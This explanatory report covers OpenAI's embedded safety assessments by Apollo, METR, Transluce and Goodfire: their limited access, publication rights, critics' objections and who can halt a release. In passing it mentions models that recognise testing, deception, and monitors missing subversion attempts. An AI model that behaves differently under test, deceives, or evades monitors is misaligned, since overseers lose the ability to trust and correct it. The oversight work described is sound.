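Outside testers have often received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear when staff use a model internally, and many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Apollo therefore calls for evaluators who work inside the company with the same access as employees.

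Anthropic had pledged to admit such evaluators, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people working within OpenAI for four months on the four claims about subversion.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests missed. Within that run it sets its own priorities. The two have not yet agreed on the scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors.
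- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers find problems during training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is those researchers.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the access, which OpenAI calls "deep", covers intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September.

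The published terms give outside assessors less access than an employee has. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the two are not comparable. Transluce's staff can see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests, many records of earlier runs and documents from safety cases. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to.

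Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal, even though internal use was one of Apollo's main reasons for wanting embedded evaluators. The full findings will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee. thezvi reports that Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

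The assessors secured some protection against misleading omissions. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo's agreement rules out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. Readers may therefore learn that evidence is missing even when they cannot see it, but they will still have to take some conclusions on trust.

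Critics quickly compared the terms with Altman's promise. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group. She objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees the company has not approved in advance.

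thezvi welcomes the pilots but concludes that they do not fulfil the pledge. His most important objection is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An assessor with that task could settle some disputes quickly, such as the one about Google's Deep Think. Transluce's planned follow-up in early 2027 comes nearest, because OpenAI intends to provide information on how test results affect its release decisions.

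### Reviewing reasons and stopping a release

An assessor who finds a serious flaw can report it, but the published terms do not let her block the release. Transluce can take a disagreement over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, under terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

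| Who | What they can review | Whether they can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Agreed models, records and questions | The published terms give them no say |
| Outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports | The reports with few or no redactions, in certain circumstances | No, but they can criticise the reasoning publicly |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Safety decisions and Transluce's full findings | Yes |
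| California's attorney general | Compliance with a published framework | Only by persuading a court to order it |
| European Commission | A company's documents and the model itself | It can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |

A reviewer without a veto can still change a decision. If Apollo told the committee that OpenAI's monitors miss most attempts at subversion, the members would find it hard to approve a safety case that relied on those monitors. But Apollo's findings have to arrive before the decision is made. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Astra within eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026. At that pace, it would release several more models during Apollo's four months.

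A body with a veto can end a dispute even when the framework's text is unclear. Suppose Tarn's head of biosecurity and head of product disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and a committee votes four to three to withhold the model. The vote stops the release, but it does not show that the four read "acceptable" correctly. With three new members, the committee might decide the next case the other way.

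The Commission's decisions could be challenged in the EU's courts, so it would have to give reasons that judges could examine. Over many years, the courts' rulings could give "acceptable" a more definite meaning, as court decisions have done for "reasonable" care.
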